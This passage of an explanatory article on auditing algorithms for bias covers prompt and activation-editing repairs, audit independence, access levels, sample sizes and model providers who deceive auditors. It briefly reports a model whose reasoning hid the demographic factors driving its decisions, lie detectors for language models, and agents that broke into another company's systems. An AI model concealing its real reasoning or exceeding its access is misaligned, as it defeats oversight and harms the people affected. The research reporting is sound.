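When a language model writes a biased program, developers can leave the model alone and repair the program. Chen, Tang and Storer (June 2026) had three cooperating models do this:

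1. A generator writes the function.
2. A measuring program calculates the share of people whose result changes with the protected attribute.
3. An auditor reads the function and this share, decides whether the function is biased, and explains why.
4. If it is, a refiner rewrites the function and the process returns to the second step, for up to five rewrites.

They compared this loop with a simpler method, which put three worked examples in the prompt, each explaining how to treat the protected attribute. These are the shares of GPT-4o's functions that were biased:

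| Task | Protected attribute | No repair | Three-model loop | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Sex | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Income | Age | 99% | 47% | 6% |
| Income | Sex | 78% | 4% | 0% |
| Reoffending | Age | 82% | 4% | 7% |
| Reoffending | Sex | 74% | 1% | 0% |

The explanations seem essential to the simpler method. Examples without explanations reduced sex bias in the income functions only to 41% and slightly increased age bias in the reoffending functions. The loop did worst on age in the income task, possibly because the auditor did not always treat age as an attribute the function should ignore.

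The results do not include a measure of accuracy, so a function that gave everyone the same answer would count as a perfect repair. Sensible repairs can also produce different decisions. The earlier credit function gave men an extra point, which decided the result for people with high savings and long loans. Deleting that point makes the function reject all of these people, but if the pass mark is also lowered from three to two, the function approves them all. Neither version depends on sex, and only repayment data can show which is the better lending rule.

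### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest fix to try is telling a language model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still works when a hiring prompt looks more like one an employer would write. They took information technology workers' résumés, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, and the main results average over all four.

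In the simple version of the test, four open-weight models (whose internals anyone can download) had racial gaps in interview rates of under 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

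Removing the diversity language from Meta's page left gaps of similar size, which suggests that the language was not the main cause of the preference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test an instruction, find no bias, and then bring the bias back by adding an ordinary hiring requirement.

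Reading the model's reasoning didn't reveal the problem either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

These were 2025 models, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in current ones. The prompts also usually lacked a detailed job description, and adding one might change the results.

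### Editing internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried removing the information about race and sex that the model uses. As a language model reads text, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts about White people and for prompts about Black people, and took the difference as a direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

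$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the activation, $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint. Suppose the two groups average 1 and 3 along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that $b = 2$. An activation of $(1, 3)$ sits at 3. The edit subtracts $(0.6, 0.8)$, which leaves $(0.4, 2.2)$, and this sits at 2. Anything at right angles to the direction stays the same. (The actual method also rescales the activations before finding the direction.)

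With this edit, the gaps in the open-weight models were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the realistic prompts. The researchers had found the directions using short artificial scenarios, so the edit carried over to longer prompts and real résumés. It also worked when they removed names and signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network, a cue that had made the models favour applicants from historically Black colleges.

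The repair lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU does not measure how well a model chooses employees, so the effect on hiring quality is unknown. The study examined only bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women. An employer using a commercial model usually cannot make this repair because it requires access to the model's internals.

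Other internal edits have generalized less well. Karvonen and Marks cite work by Nguyen and Tan, who roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but found that the improvement carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

### Checking a repair

A model can become fair on its training data without becoming equally fair on new data, a problem that Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) found that fairness scores also depend heavily on how the tester samples the test cases.

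A developer can guard against both problems with a few steps:

1. Before the repair, set aside actual records or prompts, and generate a separate set of tests with a different search tool or different templates. Use neither for training.
2. Run the old and new models on both sets. Compare accuracy, approval rates and refusals for each group.
3. Search the repaired model for new failures, since the old ones came from a different model.
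4. Test protected attributes that the repair did not target.
5. Repeat the tests after every update to the model, the prompt or the settings.

This invented example shows why the second step needs separate figures for each group. A lender tests a repair on 1,000 men and 1,000 women whom it kept out of training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures that still fail | 100% | 3% |
| Decisions that change with sex | 8% | 2% |
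| Accuracy, everyone | 85% | 84% |
| Accuracy, men | 86% | 88% |
| Accuracy, women | 84% | 80% |
| Men approved | 60% | 58% |
| Women approved | 48% | 40% |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Despite the apparent success in the first three rows, the new model rejects 80 women whom the old one approved, and 60 of them would have repaid. It also rejects 20 more men, none of whom would have repaid.

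The test for paired decisions from the résumé studies can show whether the women's loss of accuracy is due to chance. The repair made 60 decisions about women wrong and corrected 20, so $\chi^2$ is $(40 - 1)^2 / 80$, or about 19, far above the cut-off of 3.84. With only 100 women and the same proportions, the counts would be 6 and 2 and $\chi^2$ would be about 1.1, so the developer could not distinguish the harm from chance. Real lenders have a further difficulty because they rarely learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid.

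Even a change of settings is reason enough to test again. When Chen, Tang and Storer let GPT-4o search the web, the share of its income functions biased by marital status fell from 93% to 22%, but the share of its reoffending functions biased by age rose from 82% to 100%.

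## Choosing an auditor and the terms of the audit

A developer who tests their own repair to a model has a stake in the result. An outside auditor may not, but the findings still depend on terms set before the testing begins. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care. The systems differ mainly in who sets the scope, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection the auditor gets, which professional standards apply, and what has to happen after the audit.

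### Settling the terms

Definitions of "third-party" vary, so the label doesn't show who chose and paid the auditor. If a vendor pays a consultancy to audit its hiring tool, the audit is second-party under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) and external under those of Cen and Alur in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Raji and colleagues note that some people would still call it third-party.

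The scope has to state which version of the system will be audited, with what settings and for what use. Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over settings after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress and it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting and so probably the one customers used. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing systems as people actually use them. In this case, an auditor would need to find out what settings police departments choose.

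The pass mark also needs to be written down before anyone sees the results. A tool can pass the four-fifths rule and still show a statistically significant gap, so a company that sees both figures first can pick the criterion that suits it.

Control over publication matters as much as control over the testing. Raji and colleagues cite the audit that HireVue, a hiring-software vendor, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA as a case where the client's role in publication compromised the auditor's work. A contract can deny the company a veto over publication, as the pymetrics agreement did, and still let it correct factual errors.

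Someone has to decide what follows a bad result, since a company may otherwise ignore it. A contract can set a repair deadline and provide funding for a second test, and a law can add penalties. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. For a company with TikTok's 2024 revenue of roughly €21 billion, that would be about €1.3 billion.

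### Gender Shades: naming companies without their consent

An auditor who works without the company's cooperation can set most of these terms alone. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products that classify faces as male or female from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three products were on sale to software developers, so the researchers needed only the access any customer had.

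Existing test collections contained mostly photographs of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers gathered official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final decisions on skin type. The researchers then counted errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

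IBM's product classified 87.9% of the faces correctly overall, but it misclassified roughly 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and only one of the 385 lighter-skinned men.

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, without the company names in it, and published the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August on the same three companies and on two that the first study had not named. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified:

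| Company | Named in 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Publicizing the audit probably sped up the repairs, but the results don't show by how much. All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced theirs. The largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the study had singled out. But nobody had tested Kairos or Amazon in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. The researchers also hadn't chosen at random which companies to name.

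The companies could not have trained on the test photographs, because the researchers had not released them. But IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Much of the disagreement comes from this choice of threshold, as in Amazon's dispute with the ACLU.

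The gains also applied to only one task. A 2019 US government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

Even this audit had a tie to one of the companies it tested. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate of the three. Buolamwini was an author of both studies, so she helped assess the impact of her own work. Neither fact is a reason to reject the numbers, since the first paper lists Gebru's affiliation on its opening page and describes the test in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

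### TikTok: testing a platform with fake accounts

A more recent uncommissioned audit used pairs of invented users. The DSA forbids platforms to show minors advertising based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to infer things such as their interests. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, checked whether TikTok obeys this rule. They had public funding and no view of the system that ranks the videos, so they studied what it showed to different accounts:

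1. They opened accounts in pairs that differed in age, with one user registered as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. Each pair shared a gender, a location in Germany and one interest, such as beauty.
2. For a day, software searched for that interest and watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos.
3. For ten days in December 2025, both accounts in each pair ran at the same time for an hour a day. They engaged only with matching videos, but the software recorded everything TikTok showed them.
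4. An AI model examined three frames from each video and decided whether it was an advertisement and on what topic. Two researchers separately checked 113 videos and agreed with the model on the type of advertisement about nine times in ten.

The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because the AI model labelled its videos poorly. The other three pairs received 7,095 videos, including 1,346 advertisements. Some were *formal ads*, which TikTok is paid to promote. The rest were *creator ads*, in which influencers or brands promote products without paying TikTok. The table shows how many of each matched the account's interest. For comparison, the last column shows what share of the creator ads shown to the other two accounts in the same age group were on that topic.

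| Interest and age | Formal ads that match | Creator ads that match | Creator ads on this topic, other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 |
| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 | 12 of 326 |
| Fitness, 17 | None shown | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 |
| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 | 82 of 333 |
| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 |
| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 | 4 of 473 |

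For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 91.9% of creator ads were about beauty, compared with 5.6% for the other two minors. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the rule for formal ads but that minors still receive heavily targeted advertising from creators. TikTok passes because the DSA's definition of advertising covers only what a platform is paid to promote, and it would fail under a definition that covered all commercial content.

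The pass is uncertain because the three minors saw only 28 formal ads between them. For the gaming account, the researchers' own test found a significant match between the ads and the user's interest, but that test is unreliable with only seven ads. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

The finding on creator ads is much stronger statistically, but the main comparison mixes two kinds of advertising as well as two ages. Solarova and colleagues describe the targeting of minors with creator ads as five to eight times stronger than the targeting of adults with formal ads. Adults' creator ads were also closely matched to their interests, with differences of 60 to 87 points, against 84 to 93 for minors. Some of this may come from the feed's ordinary recommendations, since an account that likes beauty videos will receive more of them, including those that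 contain advertising. The audit also used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it can't show how much results vary between similar users.

Fake accounts may break TikTok's terms of service. The researchers rely on a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act, which they read as permitting such accounts for research on systemic risks. Auditors outside the EU may lack this protection, which is why Raji and colleagues list legal immunity among the terms to settle.

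### Commissioned audits and the accounting model

A company that wants to reassure customers or satisfy a law usually hires its own auditor. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapt the method of financial auditing to this arrangement in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They all work for BABL AI, which sells such audits, so they know the business well and have a financial interest in its growth.

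In a financial audit, the company prepares its accounts and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Lam and colleagues propose the same division of labour for AI. The company tests its own system, and the auditor checks that work against a public list of criteria:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and what the audit should cover.
2. The company submits documents as evidence for each criterion.
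3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion and an overall opinion. The company may first correct factual errors.
5. The system receives a certificate that states whether it passed.

Their list for hiring tools has 14 main criteria. Eight cover the bias analysis, three cover whether someone at the company is responsible for bias, and three cover the company's risk assessment. Findings in one part can affect what the auditor should check in another. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should check whether the impact ratios take page position into account, because a tool could "recommend" men and women equally often while listing the women on page two.

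Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge their own work, but concede that direct testing guards against rubber-stamping better than checking documents does. Checking documents also lets the company choose the data, so the auditor may never see what it left out.

A pass can also mean less than readers expect. The main criteria require the company to disclose its impact ratios and calculate statistical significance, but they don't set a minimum ratio. As written, they seem to allow a carefully documented tool with a ratio of 0.6 to pass.

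### Can a paid auditor be independent?

Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the company, or if the company pays for the audit under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Critics doubt that auditors paid by the company stay independent in a market where companies choose their own auditors.

The main worry is *opinion shopping*, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve. This can work even if no auditor is corrupt. Suppose a tool deserves to fail, but each auditor independently has a 20% chance of passing it through leniency or error. A company that hires five auditors has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one pass, and it can then publish only a favourable report.

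Lam and colleagues say that little prevented this in early 2024, and that strict independence rules were a business risk for firms that adopted them. Auditors of New York hiring tools, for instance, had an incentive to meet only the legal minimum. This testimony is somewhat credible because it reflects badly on the witnesses' own industry. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), written from outside the industry, similarly describes a field driven largely by traditional auditing firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. None of this shows how often AI auditors soften their findings, and the HireVue case is a single example.

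Defenders of paid audits reply that clients also pay financial auditors, and that rules manage the resulting conflict of interest. Regulators such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States oversee those auditors. Similar protections for AI audits could include a ban on selling other services to the same client, a limit on how long an auditor keeps a client (the DSA allows ten consecutive years), and legal liability for false assurance.

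Liability deters false assurance only if someone is likely to discover it. If a lenient pass brings an auditor $100,000 in future business and has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $2 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. At a 25% chance, it need only exceed $400,000. This is one argument for publishing audits in enough detail for others to check them.

The record in other fields supports the defenders only in part. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit systems they surveyed had specific standards and all gave auditors some access to confidential information. But having rules doesn't prove that they work. The United States tightened its rules for financial auditors in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also sold it consulting services. Raji and colleagues are more critical of audits of companies' environmental and social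 claims, where vague standards can turn a certificate into "cheap talk". The accounting model therefore looks workable where standards are precise and enforced, but in early 2024 AI auditing lacked both precise standards and enforcement.

Standards and auditor training were at an early stage. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how organizations manage AI, and the engineering association IEEE and the non-profit ForHumanity offered training for auditors. Lam and colleagues found that no set of audit criteria had yet been widely adopted, and that most auditors still learned on the job. Meeting a management standard also doesn't show that a tool is unbiased, since a company can have sound procedures and still have a tool with poor impact ratios.

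*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) proposes that the law require independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings for peer review, and notice to people subject to algorithmic decisions. It also proposes involving the people most at risk of harm, taking account of reported incidents, and evaluating and perhaps accrediting auditors. These proposals draw on a survey of 152 people in or near the field and ten interviews with industry leaders, so they reflect practitioners' opinions about what would help, not tests of the measures.

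Another solution is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Public agencies inspect nursing homes in the United States, for example. But agencies often lack the staff to inspect everyone, and Raji and colleagues found that public inspections tend to follow complaints or signs of risk. Inspecting AI systems this way would miss any bias that nobody has noticed.

### Judging the independence of an audit report

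Readers can check most of the following in the audit report or by asking the auditor. If they can't get an answer either way, they should assume the less favourable one.

1. **Who chose the auditor, and who paid?** A regulator's choice is better than the company's. If the company paid, look for the safeguards that applied.
2. **What else does the auditor sell to this client?** Consulting work or the prospect of repeat business gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.
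3. **Who ran the tests?** If the company did, check whether the auditor reran any of them and who selected the data.
4. **Which version, settings and users did the audit cover?** Compare these with how customers use the system, and look for groups that the audit left out.
5. **Who set the pass mark, and when?** A criterion chosen after the results came in proves little. So does one that no system could fail.
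6. **Who could change or block the report?** A right to correct errors is normal, but a veto means that only good news would have appeared.
7. **Did other auditors examine the same system?** Ask for every audit the company commissioned, including unfinished ones.
8. **Who can punish the auditor for a false pass?** Membership of a professional body counts for little unless that body can expel people.
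9. **Could someone else repeat the work?** Published methods, code or data let outsiders check the result even when the auditor had a conflict of interest.

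## Getting enough access and data, and checking the system is the one in use

Even an independent auditor can test only what the company makes available. This may be just a login that returns decisions, or it may include the model, its training data and records of its past decisions. Wider access lets the auditor find more, but it raises the risk of leaking trade secrets or applicants' personal details, so companies tend to resist it.

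### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Selection rates, impact ratios, and whether changing an attribute changes a decision | How close a rejected applicant came, and why the system rejected them |
| Scores or probabilities | Gaps too small to change many decisions, and which applicants are borderline | The cause of a gap |
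| The model's internals | Whether the model represents race or sex, and which of its parts affect the result | How people use the output |
| Training data, code and documents | Where a bias may have come from, and what the developer knew about it | How the finished model behaves |
| Logs of past decisions | What happened to actual applicants | What would have happened to a different applicant |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box access" to mean a partial view of the system, such as scores, and "outside-the-box access" to mean access to data, code, documents and details of how customers use the system.

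An auditor who can inspect every part of a hiring model still needs the logs to learn who applied, and logs often don't record applicants' race or sex. The auditor also can't tell how a model behaves from its training data alone because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can produce models that differ widely in accuracy and fairness.

Documents can still reveal a questionable choice early. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emotional reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not recognize the weighting as a problem until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have pushed the company to justify or drop it.

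Companies can give auditors access and still limit leaks. Casper and colleagues describe remote interfaces that let auditors analyze a model without letting them copy it. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and the company then runs them on the real one. Auditors can also work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.

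Working on site doesn't guarantee broad access, though. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

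### The case against relying on decisions alone

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries alone can't rule out failures, and auditors tend to miss the ones they didn't think to look for. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. An auditor who sees only the final output can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a chatbot's filter blocks biased replies, the model behind it may look fair until a customer uses it without the filter.

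Casper and colleagues suggest using internal access to check whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. The auditor uses a classifier to try to predict a user's politics from the model's internal calculations. If no classifier can do this, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander than any set of sample conversations could give. The same approach should work for an applicant's race.

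They also argue that internal access makes searches for failures more effective. The results for bias searches on tabular data are less clear. In the one-hour comparison on census data, ExpGA, which doesn't use gradients, found far more discriminatory instances than ADF, which does.

Companies have taken the opposite position. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Cen and Alur take a middle position. They want black-box access as a minimum, because it gives direct evidence about the finished model and the same test still works after the company changes the model's design. They would add other access where a particular question requires it.

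### An experiment with 1,650 small models

Goyal and colleagues measured how much internal access helps compared with more queries or more computing power. Their first experiment was about estimating a fairness gap, meaning the difference between two groups' approval rates:

1. They trained 1,650 small neural networks to make yes-or-no decisions about invented people, each described by a group label and four numbers. The training rewarded some networks for treating the groups differently and penalized others, which produced a wide range of gaps.
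2. They measured each network's true gap on 10,000 invented people.
3. Another neural network acted as the auditor. For each estimate it received 4, 10, 50 or 100 people, half from each group, along with the tested network's responses. It learned from 1,155 of the networks, and the researchers then tested it on 253 others.
4. They varied what the auditor network could see, starting with decisions, then adding the raw score and the three hidden layers one at a time. They also varied its size from 500 to 200,000 parameters.

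| Change | Fall in average error |
|---|---|
| More queries per estimate, with at least 10,000 parameters | 4 to 10 percentage points |
| A larger auditor network | 2 to 10 points |
| More access to the tested network | 1 to 3 points |

With 100 queries and a large auditor network, decisions alone gave quite accurate estimates of the fairness gap. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of decisions, and the hidden layers add little information beyond the decisions.

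The result for queries should apply to real audits better than the result for computing power. The auditor network's input included the distance between every pair of people, so 100 queries became 5,450 numbers, which the smallest networks had to process with only one neuron per layer. A human auditor would subtract one approval rate from the other, which needs almost no computing power. The auditor network also learned from more than a thousand models with known gaps, which no real auditor has.

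The tested networks had five inputs and 56 hidden neurons, so they are a poor guide to how useful internal access to a large commercial model would be. But measuring the gap between men's and women's approval rates takes the same number of random queries for any two models with the same rates, even if one has a thousand parameters and the other a trillion.

In a separate experiment, Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access varied among large models. They trained detectors to recognize lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the models' internals as well as their text raised the score by 0.21 for one model but only 0.08 for another. With full access and the most data, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.

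Their fairness experiment tested a different task, so it doesn't refute the case for wider access. An auditor can usually calculate an impact ratio without access to the system's internals, but that access is much more useful when the auditor is looking for unknown failures or the cause of a gap.

### How many queries a five-point gap takes

Suppose a system approves 50% of men and 45% of women. An auditor who samples at random wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The number of people needed from each group is roughly

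$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\bigl[p_a(1-p_a) + p_b(1-p_b)\bigr]}{(p_a - p_b)^2}$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the approval rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. Here that gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 men and 1,560 women.

Other aims need very different samples:

| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Estimate the gap to within 5 points, with 95% confidence | 765 |
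| Detect a 5-point gap, with an 80% chance of success | 1,560 |
| Show that a 5-point gap exceeds a limit of 3 points, with the same chance | 9,750 |
| Estimate the gap to within 1 point, with 95% confidence | 19,100 |

A sample of 765 per group is too small to reliably detect a five-point gap. Its margin of error is also five points, so if the true gap were five points, about half of all such samples would show a smaller gap, and the auditor would report no significant difference.

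An auditor needs an even larger sample when the groups are unequal in size. If women were only 10% of the sample, the auditor would need about 8,630 people in total instead of 3,120. Auditors can avoid this by sending equal numbers of queries from each group, but only if they can choose the queries rather than relying on past applicants.

Paired tests can need far fewer queries. Suppose changing the sex on an application flips the decision for 10% of people, with 7.5% doing better as men and 2.5% as women. The net gap is again five points, but about 306 pairs, or 612 queries, would be enough to detect it. Paired tests would still miss any part of the gap that comes from proxies.

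### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance may keep paying for queries long after the answer is clear. But checking for significance after every query and stopping at the first positive result makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance to get one.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a stopping rule designed for repeated checks. The auditor first sets the largest acceptable gap, here five percentage points. After each query, a program finds the pair of approval rates that best fits the results with a gap above five points, and the pair that fits best with a gap of five points or less. It then compares the two:

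$$\Lambda = \log \frac{\text{likelihood of the results under the best fit with a gap above 5 points}}{\text{likelihood of the results under the best fit with a gap of 5 points or less}}$$

If $\Lambda$ reaches 2.77, the results are 16 times as likely under the larger gap, and the auditor reports a violation. If it falls to −1.56, they are 4.75 times as likely under the smaller gap, and the system passes. Otherwise, the auditor sends another query, up to a limit of 4,000.

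In this invented audit, the system approves 60% of men and 45% of women at every check:

| Men and women tested | $\Lambda$ | Likelihood ratio | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 1.01 | 2.7 | Continue |
| 200 of each | 2.02 | 7.5 | Continue |
| 280 of each | 2.83 | 17 | Stop and report a violation |

If the rates were 50% and 49% instead, the system would pass after about 970 people from each group.

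Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried the rule on models that predict income from two sets of US survey records, with sex as the protected attribute. They ran each audit 20 times using only the models' decisions. These are the results for one model on each dataset:

| Data and measure | True gap | Average queries | Correct | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older census data, statistical parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
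| California 2018, statistical parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| California 2018, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Older census data, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The rule saves the most queries when the gap is far above the limit. Closer to the limit it often runs out, though it gave no wrong answers in these four cases. For another model, it wrongly reported a violation in two of 20 runs. The researchers do not claim an exact error rate for the rule.

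Using the full sample every time gave the correct answer in at least 95% of runs in all four cases. In the last row, this comparison is unfair to the stopping rule because the full sample could not give a wrong answer. Its 3,362 people were the entire pool the researchers had used to calculate the true gap.

Audits sometimes needed far fewer queries when auditors could see the model's scores and not only its decisions. For statistical parity on the California data, audits took an average of 2,349 queries with decisions, 2,157 with probabilities and 708 with logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates probabilities. This is a larger benefit than Goyal and colleagues found, but the audits that used scores compared average scores instead of approval rates and set a separate limit for each kind of score, so some of the reduction may come from the choice of limit. For equal opportunity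 on the same data, the audits that used logits were mostly inconclusive, even though the model complied.

The audit terms should specify what happens after an inconclusive result. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in court. If the rules presume that a system is fair, the company is free to use it after an inconclusive audit. But if the company has to prove fairness, the same result keeps the system off the market until someone collects more evidence.

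### When the audited system may not be the one in use

All these calculations assume that the auditor is testing the system that makes the real decisions. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice, but this is true only under that assumption. A company can show auditors a system that behaves better than the one in use. The two can also differ without any intent to deceive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarization during which Facebook's algorithm changed without notice.

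Internal access matters much more here. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and built a detector to judge whether a reported answer was the model's actual answer to the auditor's query. Half the reported answers were false. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the detector scored about 0.50 with decisions alone, regardless of its size or the number of queries it learned from. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing.

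Those averages imply a score of about 0.69 with full access, so even then the detector would often misjudge individual answers. The result also depends on how well the researchers disguised the false answers. In an easier version, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection.

A larger audit doesn't fully solve the problem. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculated how large a gap between groups could be if a company kept its decisions on the audited records but changed any others. Suppose the company approves half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women. Even if the auditor chooses the 400 most useful records, the gap between men's and women's approval rates across all 2,000 people could later reach 60 percentage points. With 900 records, the limit falls to 10 points. These are worst cases, and the gaps were smaller in experiments with actual models. *Under manipulations,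 are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) found that models able to fit more complicated patterns are harder to audit reliably from their decisions alone.

The detector had only one answer to evaluate and nothing independent to compare it with. Most safeguards give the auditor something to compare or restrict what the company can change.

| Safeguard | Guarantee | Assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
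| Comparing two data sources | Reveals mismatches larger than the sources' normal disagreement | The second source is genuine and outside the company's control | Collecting the second source |
| Using prior knowledge | Flags answers that a reasonably accurate model would not give | The auditor's data are correct and the company has not seen them | Collecting labelled data and keeping them secret |
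| Concealing the audit queries | The company cannot tell which answers the auditor will use | The larger pool is representative, and the auditor knows some of the true answers | The company has to answer the whole pool |
| Cryptographic proof | The answers came from the model the company committed to | The company cooperates, and someone checks the proofs | Computing time |

### Comparing answers with independent evidence

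*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers a company gives its auditors with a trusted second source, which could be the decisions that actual applicants received. The two sources don't have to match exactly, provided the auditor has a statistical model of how often they disagree for innocent reasons.

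Suppose old records and rounding normally cause 5% of answers to differ. Among 400 applicants, the auditor would expect about 20 mismatches, with a standard error of about 4.4. If 48 answers differ, the excess is more than six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If 24 differ, the auditor can't distinguish a small problem from noise. Even a large excess doesn't establish intent, since the company may have updated its model.

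An auditor without a second source can use prior knowledge of the task. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), this knowledge is a set of records for which the auditor already has the correct answers. The auditor treats a model as plausible only if it makes reasonably few errors on these records. If a company says its system is 85% accurate but it answers only 74% of 500 such records correctly during the audit, the difference is nearly seven standard errors.

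The difference might mean that someone altered the answers or that the system is less accurate than the company said. The records have to stay private, because the protection fails if the company knows what is in them. Past decisions also make poor "correct answers" if the people who made them were biased.

### Concealing which queries count

Godinot and colleagues developed a way to keep the audit sample secret even though the company supplies the answers:

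1. The company and the auditor agree on a large pool of test applicants.
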